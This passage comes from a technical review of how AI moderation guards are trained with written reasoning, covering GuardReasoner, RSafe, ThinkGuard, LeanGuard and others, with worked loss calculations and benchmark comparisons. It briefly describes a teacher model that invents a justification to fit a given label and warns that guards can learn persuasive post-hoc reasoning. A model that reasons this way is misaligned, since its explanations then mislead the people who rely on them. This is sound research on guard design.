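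If the guard starts identical to the reference, A and B are both 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and an item with weight 1 has a loss of 0.69. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of the right output by 10 and lowers that of the wrong output by 10. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.01, so A − B is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, σ(0.2) is about 0.55, and the loss falls only to 0.60. With such a small β, the guard can move far from the reference before the loss flattens. The researchers also kept the imitation loss in the training objective, with a weight of 2, to prevent the model from collapsing.

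The weight gives more influence to items that the model usually gets wrong:

α = 1 + Norm(k_wrong − k_right, γ)

Here k_wrong and k_right are the numbers of wrong and right outputs, and Norm rescales their difference to between −γ and γ, with γ = 0.2. Suppose each item has four outputs and the rescaling is linear, so that 2, the largest difference a mixed item can have, becomes 0.2.

| Wrong outputs | Right outputs | Difference | Weight α |
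|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 |

The hardest items then count one and a half times as much as the easiest. However, an item that the model gets wrong three times out of four may be mislabelled, in which case the extra weight pushes the guard harder towards a mistake.

The method also treats any output with the right labels as a good example, regardless of its reasoning. This is risky when there are few possible answers, because a model can easily guess correctly. On a single yes-or-no label, a model guessing at random would produce both right and wrong outputs in four tries 87.5 percent of the time (1 − 2 × 0.5⁴). Training would then favor whatever reasoning accompanied the correct guesses. The fine-tuned guard does much better than guessing overall, but this stage uses the items on which it is least consistent.

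The stage added less than one point of F1 at each model size. Without this stage, Na came within 0.12 points of the released 1-billion-parameter guard. Nearly all of GuardReasoner's performance seems to come from the fine-tuning.

### The headline scores

These are the F1 scores that Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 for the 13 test sets.

| Model | Prompt harm | Response harm | Refusal | Average |
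|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner 8B | 81.09 | 81.22 | 89.96 | 84.09 |
| WildGuard 7B | 77.99 | 77.95 | 89.94 | 81.96 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 77.68 | 79.06 | 88.51 | 81.75 |
| GPT-4o with chain of thought | 78.00 | 74.45 | 83.41 | 78.62 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68.47 | 64.97 | 56.32 | 63.25 |

The largest GuardReasoner model beat GPT-4o, which generated its training data, by 5.47 points. (The paper's abstract gives 5.74, apparently with two digits transposed.) It beat Llama Guard 3, which started from a base model of the same family and size, by 20.84 points. It beat WildGuard, a slightly smaller guard that generates no reasoning, by only 2.13 points.

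The large gaps are partly due to how the researchers set up the comparison. The average gives each of the three tasks equal weight, although only two of the 13 test sets are about refusal. Llama Guard 3 labels content as safe or unsafe and has no label for refusal, so the refusal task lowers its average. On the two harm tasks alone, the gap shrinks from 20.8 to 14.4 points. GPT-4o declined to process 36.8 percent of the requests on average, apparently because they contained harmful text, and the researchers counted those cases as verdicts of "harmful" or "refusal".

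GuardReasoner also had an advantage because six of the 13 test sets come from the same four projects as its training data. On the OpenAI Moderation set, which contributed no training items, the 8B guard scored 72.0, behind GPT-4o with chain of thought (76.8) and Llama Guard 3 (79.7). GuardReasoner was a strong guard in 2025, but its average is a better guide to its performance on content that resembles its training data than on unfamiliar content.

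Other guards have since caught up. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that also handles images, video and audio, and compares it with older guards on a partly different collection of text datasets. The 8B GuardReasoner scores 80.8 there on prompts and 77.3 on responses. Qwen3Guard, which writes no reasoning, scores higher on prompts only in its loose mode (84.2, versus 76.8 in strict mode) and higher on responses only in its strict mode (78.8, versus 76.3 in loose mode).

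### Logical rules over category scores

R²-Guard, the 2024 system that applies weighted logical rules to classifiers' outputs, needs no written reasoning to learn from. Kang and Li call each combination of true and false categories a world μ and give it the score

F(μ) = ∏ᵢ [ pᵢμᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − μᵢ) ] × exp( Σⱼ wⱼ · 1[μ satisfies rule j] )

pᵢ is the classifiers' probability for category i, μᵢ is 1 if the category is true in that world and 0 if false, and wⱼ is the weight of rule j. The product measures how well the world matches the classifiers' probabilities, and the exponential raises the world's score for the rules it satisfies.

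Suppose the classifiers give a text a probability of 0.8 for "self-harm" but only 0.4 for "unsafe". The only rule is that self-harm implies unsafe, with a weight of 1.

| Self-harm | Unsafe | Fit with classifiers | Obeys the rule? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | yes, × 2.72 | 0.87 |
| true | false | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | no, × 1 | 0.48 |
| false | true | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | yes, × 2.72 | 0.22 |
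| false | false | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | yes, × 2.72 | 0.33 |

The two unsafe worlds account for 1.09 of the total score of 1.89, so the probability of "unsafe" rises from 0.40 to 0.57. The rule penalizes the contradictory combination of content being both self-harm and safe.

The weights can be learned from synthetic data. Kang and Li drew random category scores, discarded draws that contradicted the rules, and labelled a draw unsafe if any category scored above 0.5. Weights learned this way worked about as well as weights learned from real examples. The calculation soon becomes slow as variables are added, because n variables produce 2ⁿ worlds. Splitting the categories into loosely related groups cut the time to 6 percent of the original with almost no loss of accuracy.

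To test the logic, the researchers compared it with taking the highest score from the same classifiers. The logic raised the average area under the precision-recall curve (a summary of accuracy over all thresholds, where 1 is perfect) from 0.816 to 0.869 across six test sets. Llama 2, prompted to reason step by step, reached only 0.712, but it was a small chatbot not trained for this task. GuardReasoner later outscored R²-Guard on the two sets that Liu and colleagues compared, with 0.911 against 0.830 on BeaverTails and 0.941 against 0.882 on XSTest. The XSTest comparison is fairer because GuardReasoner had trained on BeaverTails data.

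R²-Guard's rules are easy to inspect and change, but people have to write them, and each new category needs its own classifier. The rules also can't catch what all the classifiers miss. For example, if no classifier flags a request to hide a "haircut" in an asset valuation, the rules won't detect the fraud.

### Rewarding the verdict

A developer can also skip the example reasoning altogether. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RSafe*, started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chat model, and told it to reason step by step about a list of safety categories before answering "safe" or "unsafe". They then used reinforcement learning on about 10,000 public examples, less than a tenth of GuardReasoner's number. The model wrote several outputs for each example, and a simple program gave each output the reward

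ρ = λ · fmt + (1 − λ) · acc

The format score fmt is 1 if the output contains reasoning followed by an answer in the required form, and 0 otherwise. The accuracy score acc is 1 if the format is correct and the answer matches the label, and 0 otherwise. The parameter λ sets the relative weight of the two scores.

Each output's effect on training depends on its reward minus the average reward for the same item, Aᵢ = ρᵢ − mean(ρ). Suppose λ is 0.1 and the model writes three outputs. One is right and earns 1.0, one is wrong but correctly formatted and earns 0.1, and one has no reasoning and earns 0. The average is 0.37, so A is about 0.63, −0.27 and −0.37. Training makes the right output more likely and the other two less likely. If all three outputs earn the same reward, every A is 0 and the item has no effect, so with this method too, the model learns only from items with mixed results. An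 additional penalty keeps the model close to a frozen reference.

Zheng and colleagues tested RSafe on six test sets. Its F1 scores had a simple average of 81.8, compared with 69.6 for the version without reinforcement learning and 71.5 for a version without reasoning. About three fifths of the gain from reinforcement learning came from one set, the XSTest responses, where F1 rose from 37.4 to 81.6. Before reinforcement learning, reasoning didn't improve the average, so prompting a chat model to reason was not enough to make it a good guard.

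GuardReasoner averages 82.1 in the same comparison, so RSafe nearly matched it with far less data. However, the two guards started from different base models, and RSafe's training examples came from the same six datasets as the tests. Scores for the same guard also vary between papers. Liu and colleagues report 78.8 for GuardReasoner on ToxicChat and Zheng and colleagues report 70.8, a larger gap than most of those between rival guards.

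RSafe's training used no data from WildGuardTest. RSafe scored 77.2 on it with its usual categories and 82.3 when the researchers replaced them with WildGuardTest's own. On the disguised prompts alone, the score rose from 66.8 to 71.7. The guard clearly makes some use of the policy in its prompt, but Zheng and colleagues point out that this helps only users who know what to put there. They also expect that the base model's ability will limit the guard's reasoning, since no teacher model supplies better examples.

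The reward depends only on the format and the verdict, so nobody has to write or grade explanations. As with OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, the guard isn't penalized for citing the wrong rule if its label is right. It is also penalized for sound reasoning about an item that was mislabelled. A correct answer is decent evidence of correct reasoning in mathematics, where a wrong method seldom produces the right number, but it is much weaker evidence when the only choices are "safe" and "unsafe". The reward also treats a missed threat and a false alarm as equally bad, which few operators would.

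Developers can add other goals to the reward, such as shorter output. Zhu and colleagues first fine-tune GuardReasoner-Omni on written reasoning, then apply reinforcement learning in place of GuardReasoner's preference stage. They give half a point each for correct prompt and response labels. They subtract a penalty for length only if both labels are right, so the guard can still reason at length on difficult cases. For the 7-billion-parameter guard, average output fell from 280 to 177 tokens while F1 rose by about one point on both tasks. Without the penalty, F1 rose by a similar amount but the outputs stayed as long as before.

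It isn't clear whether a guard needs example reasoning before reinforcement learning begins. *ProGuard* (2025) compares reinforcement learning on an ordinary model, on the same model after fine-tuning, and on a version already trained to reason. None of the three was best on all five tasks. They differed mainly in the length of their reasoning, which averaged 52 tokens for the ordinary model, 114 for the fine-tuned one and 66 for the one already trained to reason.

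### Giving the verdict before the explanation

ThinkGuard reverses the order. Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkGuard*, had GPT-4o and a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, write critiques of items from BeaverTails, again with the correct labels in view. They then fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 to give its verdict first and the critique afterwards. The loss is the sum of one term for the verdict and one for the critique:

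L = −Σ log P(y | x, r) − Σ log P(c | x, r, y)

Here x is the prompt, r is the response, y is the label and c is the critique. The guard writes the critique after the label, so the critique can't affect the label when the guard runs. Any benefit must come from training, where learning to explain a label may improve the model's internal representation of the text. An operator who doesn't need an explanation can stop the guard after the label to save time.

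Wen and colleagues also trained a version that explained before it decided. With 15,000 examples, its accuracy on BeaverTails was 78.1 percent, against 81.2 percent for the version that decided first, and its average F1 across harm categories was 69.3, against 76.4. With 9,000 examples the results were closer, and the explain-first version had a slightly higher overall F1 (71.0 against 69.9). These results do not support the idea that a guard does better if it thinks before it answers, although the explanations were written to follow a known label.

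On four test sets, ThinkGuard's average F1 was 74.8, compared with 64.4 for the original Llama Guard 3 and 72.3 for the same model fine-tuned on labels alone. Roughly three quarters of the improvement came from the labels. Compared with labels alone, adding critiques helped most on ToxicChat (63.5 against 56.0) and WildGuard's data (78.7 against 73.8), neither of which was in the training data. On BeaverTails, which was, the critiques lowered F1 slightly, from 83.7 to 82.3. This suggests that explanations may help a guard apply what it has learned to new kinds of text, even if the guard doesn't have to write them for every message.

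*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes CoLaGuard, a guard that first learns from written explanations. Training then gradually replaces these explanations with a fixed number of internal computation steps, so the guard writes only the labels when it runs.

### When the teacher has seen the answer

GuardReasoner, GuardReasoner-Omni and ThinkGuard all learned from a teacher model that was given the correct label. An example in the ThinkGuard paper shows how this can go wrong. A user asks how to ride the subway without paying, and the chatbot explains. The dataset labels the conversation "unsafe", in a category that covers violence, aiding and abetting, and incitement. The DeepSeek teacher first reasons that fare evasion is a form of theft, which belongs in a different category. It then writes, "But why is it under violence and aiding and abetting?" and suggests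 that a passenger who gets caught might resist. The teacher was looking for a way to justify "violence", a label that the conversation alone would not have led it to.

A guard never knows the label in advance, so it needs a method of reasoning that can find it. A justification written for a known label can include only the facts that fit, leave out the alternatives and, as in the subway case, rely on an invented connection. A guard trained on such justifications may learn to write convincing arguments for whichever label it leans towards.

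Wrong labels make the problem worse. In a test reported in *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026), teachers given a randomly chosen wrong answer in place of the correct one reached that wrong answer 59.1 percent of the time, about 46 percentage points above chance. The test wasn't about moderation, but moderation labels are often disputable, and a teacher that behaved the same way would write a plausible argument for a wrong label. Checking that the reasoning agrees with the label can't catch the error, because the teacher wrote the reasoning to fit the label.

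The best measurement of the harm comes from mathematics. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write two sets of solutions to the same 935 problems. The model was given only the problem for the first set, but for the second it was also given the answer and had to write reasoning that led to it. The researchers kept only solutions with the correct final answer and trained a copy of the model on each set in exactly the same way. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1 percent, about the same as before training, while the other copy scored 78.9 percent. The gap grew from 16.2 to 27.2 points on harder olympiad problems.

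Most of the damage came from solutions that stated the answer near the start and then argued towards it. In one group of these solutions, deleting the line where the answer first appeared, about 1.4 percent of the text, recovered 83 percent of the lost accuracy. The wording of the request also made a big difference, and seeing the answer did little harm compared with being asked to reach it. When the model could see the answer but was told to derive it first, the trained copy scored 90.7. With two more neutral instructions, it scored 93.7 and 94.3.

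GuardReasoner instructed GPT-4o to think step by step, but also to make its reasoning consistent with a conclusion it had already received. ThinkGuard required its teacher models to explain a given classification, which is closer to the most harmful instruction in the mathematics experiment.

These guards did not necessarily lose 16 points. Lee and colleagues found no penalty on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and science, where the model selects an option and has little to derive. Most moderation resembles those tests more than it does olympiad problems, so the harm to a guard's verdicts may be small, though it could be larger for a complicated policy. Lee and colleagues didn't train any guards, and neither the GuardReasoner nor the ThinkGuard paper reports a version trained on reasoning written without access to the label. That comparison would take little extra work for any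 team that already has the labelled items and a teacher model.

Some precautions are weaker than they look. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025), which trains classifiers with written reasons, gives the teacher the correct label but forbids it to state the label in its explanation. This might remove the early giveaway that did so much damage in mathematics, but the prompt still asks the teacher to justify the label. Zhu and colleagues have a language model check and revise the reasoning in three rounds. That could catch an obvious non sequitur like the subway example, but it might well miss a smooth justification.

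The more direct solution is to hide the label from the teacher. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) describes the standard procedure, in which the teacher predicts the answer itself and the developer keeps only the reasoning whose answer matches the label. This discards the items the teacher gets wrong, which are likely to include many of the hard cases that a reasoning guard is supposed to handle. In the mathematics experiment, even showing the teacher the answer for those items alone lowered the score by 4.0 points. For moderation, it would be better to send the mismatches to human reviewers, since some will be the teacher's mistakes and others will be wrong labels.

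## Testing whether the reasoning improves the verdicts

Published scores don't reliably show whether training a guard to reason makes its verdicts more accurate. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, the paper on CoLaGuard, claims that guards trained on reasoning significantly outperform guards that only classify. It bases this on CoLaGuard's average F1 across ten tests, which is 8.24 points higher than that of Llama Guard 3, a label-only guard of the same size. But WildGuard, which also outputs only labels, averages about 82.5 on the same tests, 1.3 points behind CoLaGuard, so most of the apparent advantage depends on which label-only guard is used for comparison. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) also observes that reasoning guards don't consistently beat guards without reasoning.

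These guards differ in their base models, training data, definitions of harm and training methods, so comparing any two of them does not isolate the effect of reasoning.

### Holding everything else fixed

A same-base comparison separates them. The researchers train two copies of one base model on the same items, with the same labels and the same schedule. One copy learns to write reasoning and then the labels, and the other learns to write the labels alone. The effect of reasoning is then

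Δ = F1(B, D, T, reasoning) − F1(B, D, T, labels only)

where B is the base model, D is the labelled data and T is the training recipe.

This comparison is easy to get wrong. If the reasoning data has labels that the label-only data lacks, D has changed too. The training recipe can also suit one copy better than the other. The smallest GuardReasoner outputs about 254 tokens per item, and its label-only counterpart about 19. If the loss is an average over tokens, the labels make up roughly 8 percent of what the reasoning copy learns from and all of what the other learns from. After a short training run, the reasoning copy might score lower for that reason alone. Scores also vary between training runs that differ only in their random starting point (the seed), so a small Δ from a single pair of runs may be due to chance.

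The results of four such comparisons for guards range from a huge gain to none at all.

### GuardReasoner's large gain

Liu and colleagues trained their base models on only the labels from the four datasets they had collected, and compared them with models fine-tuned on GPT-4o's reasoning that had not yet gone through the preference stage. At 1 billion parameters, average F1 was 74.71 with labels only and 81.01 with reasoning. At 8 billion, the scores were 67.48 and 83.34.

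The 15.86-point gain does not settle whether reasoning improves the verdicts, because the label-only model does not appear to be a fair baseline. It got worse as its size increased, although a larger model normally learns the same labels at least as well.

Most of the drop at 8 billion parameters came from one task, detecting refusals. The label-only model had an F1 of 87.65 on refusals when trained on WildGuard's data alone, but 56.57 when trained on all four datasets. If it had stayed at 87.65, its average over the three tasks would have been about 77.8, and the gap to the reasoning model would have been 5.5 points.

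One possible cause is missing labels. WildGuard's data covers all three tasks, whereas BeaverTails labels harm in answers and ToxicChat labels harm in users' messages. About a third of the mixed training items come from datasets other than WildGuard. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they handled items with no refusal label. If they left the label out, the model may have learned to omit it too. A guard with 90 percent precision that found only 41 percent of refusals would have an F1 of 56. The 8-billion-parameter model's outputs averaged 17.1 tokens, compared with 19.5 and 20.1 for the two smaller models, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

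The reasoning data has all three labels for every item, so the reasoning model may have learned from more labels as well as from the reasoning. This ablation can't separate the two effects.

### NVIDIA's small gain on standard tests

In *Safety Through Reasoning*, NVIDIA's Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) avoided mixing sources by training on WildGuard's data alone. They used one base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for all their main versions. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning after being shown the correct labels and told not to mention them. When the team read 100 of these explanations, they found repetition, excessive deliberation and mentions of the labels, so they filtered the data with text patterns and a second language model.

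The table gives average F1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard tests are nine public sets of prompts and responses. In the custom-policy tests, the guard gets rules it didn't train on.

| Version of the 8B guard | Standard tests | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Full reasoning | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| Full reasoning, 5,000 examples | 0.842 | 0.871 |
| One-sentence reasoning | 0.841 | 0.854 |
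| Trained in both modes, reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Trained in both modes, reasoning on | 0.846 | 0.868 |

On the standard tests, reasoning raised average F1 by 0.009, or 0.9 points on the scale used for the other guards. All of the gain came from two of the nine sets. F1 rose from 0.724 to 0.793 on the OpenAI Moderation set and from 0.879 to 0.938 on the XSTest responses. Across the other seven sets, the guard did slightly worse with reasoning (0.834) than without reasoning (0.841).

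A gain of 0.009 is also close to the ordinary variation between training runs. When Sreedhar and colleagues trained the reasoning guard on four random samples of 5,000 examples, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.005. When they repeated the main comparison on a smaller base model, Gemma 3 4B, the score on standard tests rose by more, from 0.807 to 0.830. The benefit may well be real, but it is small and uneven.

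The paper also presents reasoning guards as needing far less training data. The guard trained on 5,000 examples did as well on standard tests as the one trained on the full set of about 87,000. The average score was 0.828 with 2,500 examples, 0.780 with 1,000 and 0.746 with 500. The last score is worse than the base model's 0.774 before any of this training, but increasing the number of passes over the 500 examples from five to 50 raised it to 0.828.

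These numbers show that 5,000 examples are enough for this reasoning guard. The team never trained a label-only guard on 5,000 examples, so we can't tell whether the reasoning is why so few are enough. Most of WildGuard's data may be redundant for any guard that starts from a capable chat model.

Longer reasoning didn't help on the standard tests either. DeepSeek-R1 shortened the original explanations from an average of 15 sentences and about 300 tokens to a single sentence of about 15 tokens. A guard trained on the short versions scored 0.841, the same as with the originals. In mathematics, a model that had to compress its working this much would usually do worse, but the guard seems to need at most a brief statement of what is wrong with the text.

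Extra training on hard items made little difference. The team found the items that the guard got right only two or three times out of four, added extra copies of them to the training data and fine-tuned again, which brought the average F1 to 0.848. Reinforcement learning on the difficult items lowered the average by 1.1 percent, which suggests that the reward-based training in RSafe and Safety Reasoner may not work on every guard.

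### LeanGuard finds no gain

Na used GuardReasoner's own training data, 127,465 items that each have reasoning and all three labels, so both versions of the base model learned from the same labels. Na trained each version three times with different seeds and tested it on GuardReasoner's 13 test sets.

| Base model | Parameters | With reasoning | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
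| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

The first row matters most. Each version's scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of at most 0.4. With three runs per version, that makes a true gain of more than about one point unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a gain of half a point. Na's result therefore contradicts the 6.30-point gain that Liu and colleagues reported for the same base model, but is compatible with NVIDIA's 0.9-point gain on standard tests.

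T5, an older and smaller model, lost seven points when it had to reason first. Na suspects that early mistakes led to more mistakes later in its output. Na treats this result only as supporting evidence, which seems right, since few developers would build a reasoning guard on T5 today.

The guard that Na released, LeanGuard, is the one in the third row. It is an encoder, a type of model that reads a whole text at once and doesn't generate any. It turns the text into a list of numbers h, and three small classifiers each compute one label from h. The training loss is the sum of their errors,

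L = CE(W₁h, y₁) + CE(W₂h, y₂) + CE(W₃h, y₃)

where y₁, y₂ and y₃ are the correct labels for prompt harm, compliance and response harm, each W is the weights of one classifier, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when a classifier gives the correct label a low probability. Nothing in this loss refers to reasoning.

Na measured an average score of 82.90 for LeanGuard, compared with 82.05 for the released GuardReasoner model with 1 billion parameters and 82.50 for the one with 3 billion. But LeanGuard is built on ModernBERT, which is a different kind of model from GuardReasoner's base and has newer pretraining, so Na concludes only that a small label-only guard can be good enough. Ordinary training adjustments changed LeanGuard's score by similar amounts. Training the encoder for longer raised it to 83.37, and one alternative loss function lowered it to 81.83.

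The encoder's internal representation, h, may explain why the encoder does so well. Na reduced h to a single number per item and used it to rank harmful items above harmless ones. The area under the curve, which is the chance that a random harmful item ranks above a random harmless one, was 0.926. If one number already separates most of the items, a chain of intermediate steps can't add much. Na also found that the verdict seldom changes when the guard rewrites its reasoning, which supports the same conclusion.

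### Training on wrong labels

To test how mistakes in training data affect a light guard, Na flipped a random share of the labels and retrained it. People sometimes assume that a heavier guard with reasoning is less affected by such mistakes.

| Share of labels flipped | LeanGuard | T5, labels only |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.04 | 80.02 |
| 10% | 82.16 | 78.68 |
| 20% | 81.54 | 76.99 |
| 30% | 80.56 | 75.43 |

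LeanGuard lost about 0.8 points for each additional 10 percent of labels that were wrong, and T5 lost about 1.6. With 10 percent of its labels wrong, LeanGuard still matched the released 1-billion-parameter GuardReasoner, which had trained on the original labels.

Nobody trained a reasoning guard on the flipped labels, though, so the experiment shows that LeanGuard is robust without showing that it is more robust than a guard that reasons. Random flips are also a mild kind of error. They partly cancel out over a large dataset, whereas annotators who misunderstand a rule will mislabel the same sort of item every time, and any guard would learn that mistake. (Na separately found that LeanGuard keeps more recall than GuardReasoner when false alarms must be rare.)

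With a quarter of the corpus, the encoder still reached 81.43, about 1.5 points below its full-data score. A label-only guard can apparently learn most of what it needs from a fraction of the data too, which makes the missing control in NVIDIA's study more of a problem.

### What Na's comparison leaves out

Na concludes that reasoning doesn't measurably improve accuracy at either 1.24 or 3 billion parameters. However, the 3-billion-parameter model has no label-only version, so the claim about that size relies on the released GuardReasoner performing worse than the encoder, which is again a comparison between two different guards. The controlled evidence covers models only up to about 1 billion parameters, and small models are often poor at reasoning in general.

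The texts were also short. LeanGuard was trained with a limit of 1,024 tokens per input and matched GuardReasoner even when limited to 512. Most of the public test items fit into that length or have the decisive content near the start. Connecting a remark early in a long conversation with a request twenty messages later is a different task.

The experiment also tested only one kind of reasoning, which imitated explanations that GPT-4o had written to fit known labels. Na explicitly excludes guards that call tools, verify their answers or use more computation for reasoning when they run. The result therefore doesn't carry over to gpt-oss-safeguard, which learned to reason in a different way and takes a policy as input.

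Current tests may be too easy, as Na suspects, but they may also have too many doubtful labels for better reasoning to raise scores. Liu and colleagues asked three annotators to relabel a sample of the items that GuardReasoner had apparently got wrong, and with the corrected labels its average F1 rose from 84.09 to 90.98. That overstates the improvement, since correcting only a guard's apparent errors can hardly lower its score. Still, if a good share of the remaining mistakes are disputes about labels, better reasoning could do little to raise a guard's score.

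### Two label-only models that should agree

The sharpest conflict is between two versions of Llama 3.2 1B trained on labels alone. Liu and colleagues' version scored 74.71, while Na's, trained on nearly the same items, scored 81.42. The reasoning versions in the two papers scored almost the same, at 81.01 and 81.35. The disagreement about reasoning therefore depends on how good a label-only guard can be.

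| | GuardReasoner | LeanGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only, 1B | 74.71 | 81.42 |
| With reasoning, 1B | 81.01 | 81.35 |
| Labels | from four datasets, treatment of gaps unstated | all three for every item |
| Passes over the data | 3 | 1 |
| Items per update | 384 | 16 |
| Total updates | about 1,000 | about 8,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| What training changes | all parameters | apparently a small set of added ones |

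The training recipes differ in almost every respect. Na's model received about eight times as many updates, each based on far fewer items. The last row refers to LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains small added matrices. Na says the heavier models used LoRA but doesn't make it entirely clear whether the 1-billion-parameter model was one of them. The table shows GuardReasoner's settings for its reasoning run, and Liu and colleagues don't list separate settings for the label-only run. The two runs took about the same time on the same hardware (6.67 and 6.33 GPU hours), so the label-only model's training probably wasn't cut short.

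The items may also differ slightly. GuardReasoner's data included 5,082 ToxicChat items before GPT-4o added reasoning and 2,801 afterwards. It isn't clear which version the label-only model used, but the 2,281 missing items, out of roughly 130,000, are unlikely to explain a gap of 6.7 points.

The remaining possible explanations are the labels and the recipe, and the two papers don't contain enough information to choose between them. Missing refusal labels would explain the collapse at 8 billion parameters, but a recipe with few, large updates might also suit long explanations better than 19-token answers. Training the 1-billion-parameter model on the original labels and on the completed ones, with both recipes for each, would settle the question in four more runs. If the completed labels raised the score to about 81 under either recipe, most of GuardReasoner's reported gain from reasoning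 would actually come from better labels.

For now, Na's number is the more trustworthy of the two, because both of Na's versions had the same labels and Na repeated each run. One good label-only result is also enough to show that label-only training can score higher than the low result.

### A third comparison on the same data

In *REALGUARD*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran another controlled comparison on GuardReasoner's data, this time at all three sizes. They continued training the released GuardReasoner models, either on labels alone or on reasoning and labels. Training on labels alone gave an average F1 of 81.50 at 1 billion parameters, 82.98 at 3 billion and 82.95 at 8 billion. Training on reasoning and labels gave 82.04, 82.78 and 83.61.

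Those differences are small and reverse at 3 billion parameters. The scores for the separate tasks are more informative. Here the two harm tasks (prompts and responses) are averaged.

| Size | Harm, labels only | Harm, reasoning | Refusal, labels only | Refusal, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 78.98 | 78.66 | 86.55 | 88.80 |
| 3B | 80.68 | 79.85 | 87.58 | 88.63 |
| 8B | 80.72 | 80.66 | 87.41 | 89.51 |

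Reasoning didn't improve harm detection at any size. It improved refusal detection by one to two points. Refusal labels are useful for measuring over-refusal, but they wouldn't help an operator who mainly wants to block harmful content.

The 8-billion-parameter label-only model also scored 87.41 on refusals, far above the 56.57 in GuardReasoner's ablation. Like Na's models, it learned from data with all three labels, which makes missing labels a more likely cause of that low score. This evidence isn't conclusive, because every model in the comparison had already learned to reason before the experiment began, and the label-only versions could have kept some benefit from that training. The comparison also seems to use one run per version, so a difference of half a point means little.

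### Learning from reasoning without writing it

Training with reasoning may improve a guard's verdicts even when it writes no reasoning at test time. Sreedhar and colleagues trained one guard with reasoning for a random half of the items and labels only for the rest. A marker at the start of each prompt switched reasoning on or off. With reasoning off, this guard scored 0.847 on standard tests, against 0.832 for a guard trained on labels alone. With reasoning on, its score was almost the same, at 0.846.

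Earlier results from ThinkGuard, which writes its critique only after the verdict, suggested the same thing. Explanations seem to help partly because they give the model more information during training than a bare label does, by identifying which part of a text makes it harmful.

The effect was weaker on Gemma. The guard trained only on labels scored 0.807, while the guard trained in both modes scored 0.830 with reasoning on and 0.816 with it off, so a bit over a third of the gain remained without reasoning.

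Two other guards move the reasoning into internal computation steps that produce no text. CoLaGuard scored 83.78, against 83.77 for GuardReasoner. Its score dropped to 80.92 when the number of internal steps was cut from six to zero, but the guard had trained with those steps, which might be enough to explain the drop. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* reports no label-only model trained on the same data, so its results show that a guard can drop the written reasoning without losing accuracy, but not that it ever needed explanations. *REALGUARD* includes that comparison, and its guard with internal steps beat the label-only version by 1.19, 1.43 and 2.07 points at the three model sizes. It also beat continued training on written reasoning at every size. If these results hold up, guards are most accurate when they train on explanations but don't write them out.

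### Policies that contradict the training

NVIDIA found that writing out the reasoning helped most clearly on custom policies, where the score rose from 0.845 to 0.878. The test has two parts. DynaGuardrail (a test set unrelated to the guard DynaGuard) covers general safety, financial advice, tax advice and attempts to override a model's instructions. CoSA has five settings in which the usual rules may not apply, such as a game that tolerates slurs or a prosecutor's office that needs graphic descriptions of crimes.

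Sreedhar and colleagues print only the instructions for the reasoning mode. For a fair test, the label-only guard must also have received the custom policy. It very likely did, since it scored far higher than the original WildGuard (0.688), which can't take a custom policy as input.

Almost all of the gain came from CoSA, where F1 rose from 0.818 to 0.882. It rose from 0.720 to 0.865 in the game setting and from 0.850 to 0.947 in the book-publishing setting. On DynaGuardrail, the reported average rose only from 0.871 to 0.876, and the label-only guard scored higher on three of the four policies. The plain average of the label-only guard's four scores is 0.885, so the paper's figure of 0.871 may contain an error. Sreedhar and colleagues attribute the difference to the overlap between DynaGuardrail's rules and the categories in the training data.

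This fits the idea that reasoning helps when the guard has to set aside what it learned, for instance to allow a slur in a game that permits it. One sentence of reasoning wasn't enough for this, as the guard with one-sentence reasoning scored 0.837 on CoSA, much closer to the label-only guard than to the one with full reasoning. The guard trained in both modes also scored higher on CoSA with reasoning on (0.865) than off (0.832).

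However, the evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages. The same reasoning guard's CoSA scores had a standard deviation of 0.020 across sets of generated answers, about ten times the variation on the standard tests. On Gemma, the gain on custom policies was only 0.003 (0.831 to 0.834). CoSA scores improved slightly, but F1 on the tax advice policy fell from 0.874 to 0.745. The paper reports that the pattern holds on Gemma, particularly for custom policies, but its own table doesn't support that.

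Better training data may provide some of the same improvement as reasoning. When the team added 1,080 conversations with instructions about which topics a chatbot may discuss, the reasoning guard's score on CoSA rose from 0.862 to 0.909. They didn't try this with the label-only guard, which might catch up if it were trained on more varied rules.

Results from other policy-reading guards are mixed too. SingGuard was about two points more accurate under changed rules when it wrote its reasoning, while Song and colleagues' image guard lost nearly nine points of F1. Written reasoning has the most support when the policy is unfamiliar, but the evidence is not yet strong enough to assume it works without testing. On familiar categories of harm, controlled comparisons with matched labels suggest a gain of a point or two at most, and a guard can get much of that from training on explanations without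 writing any.

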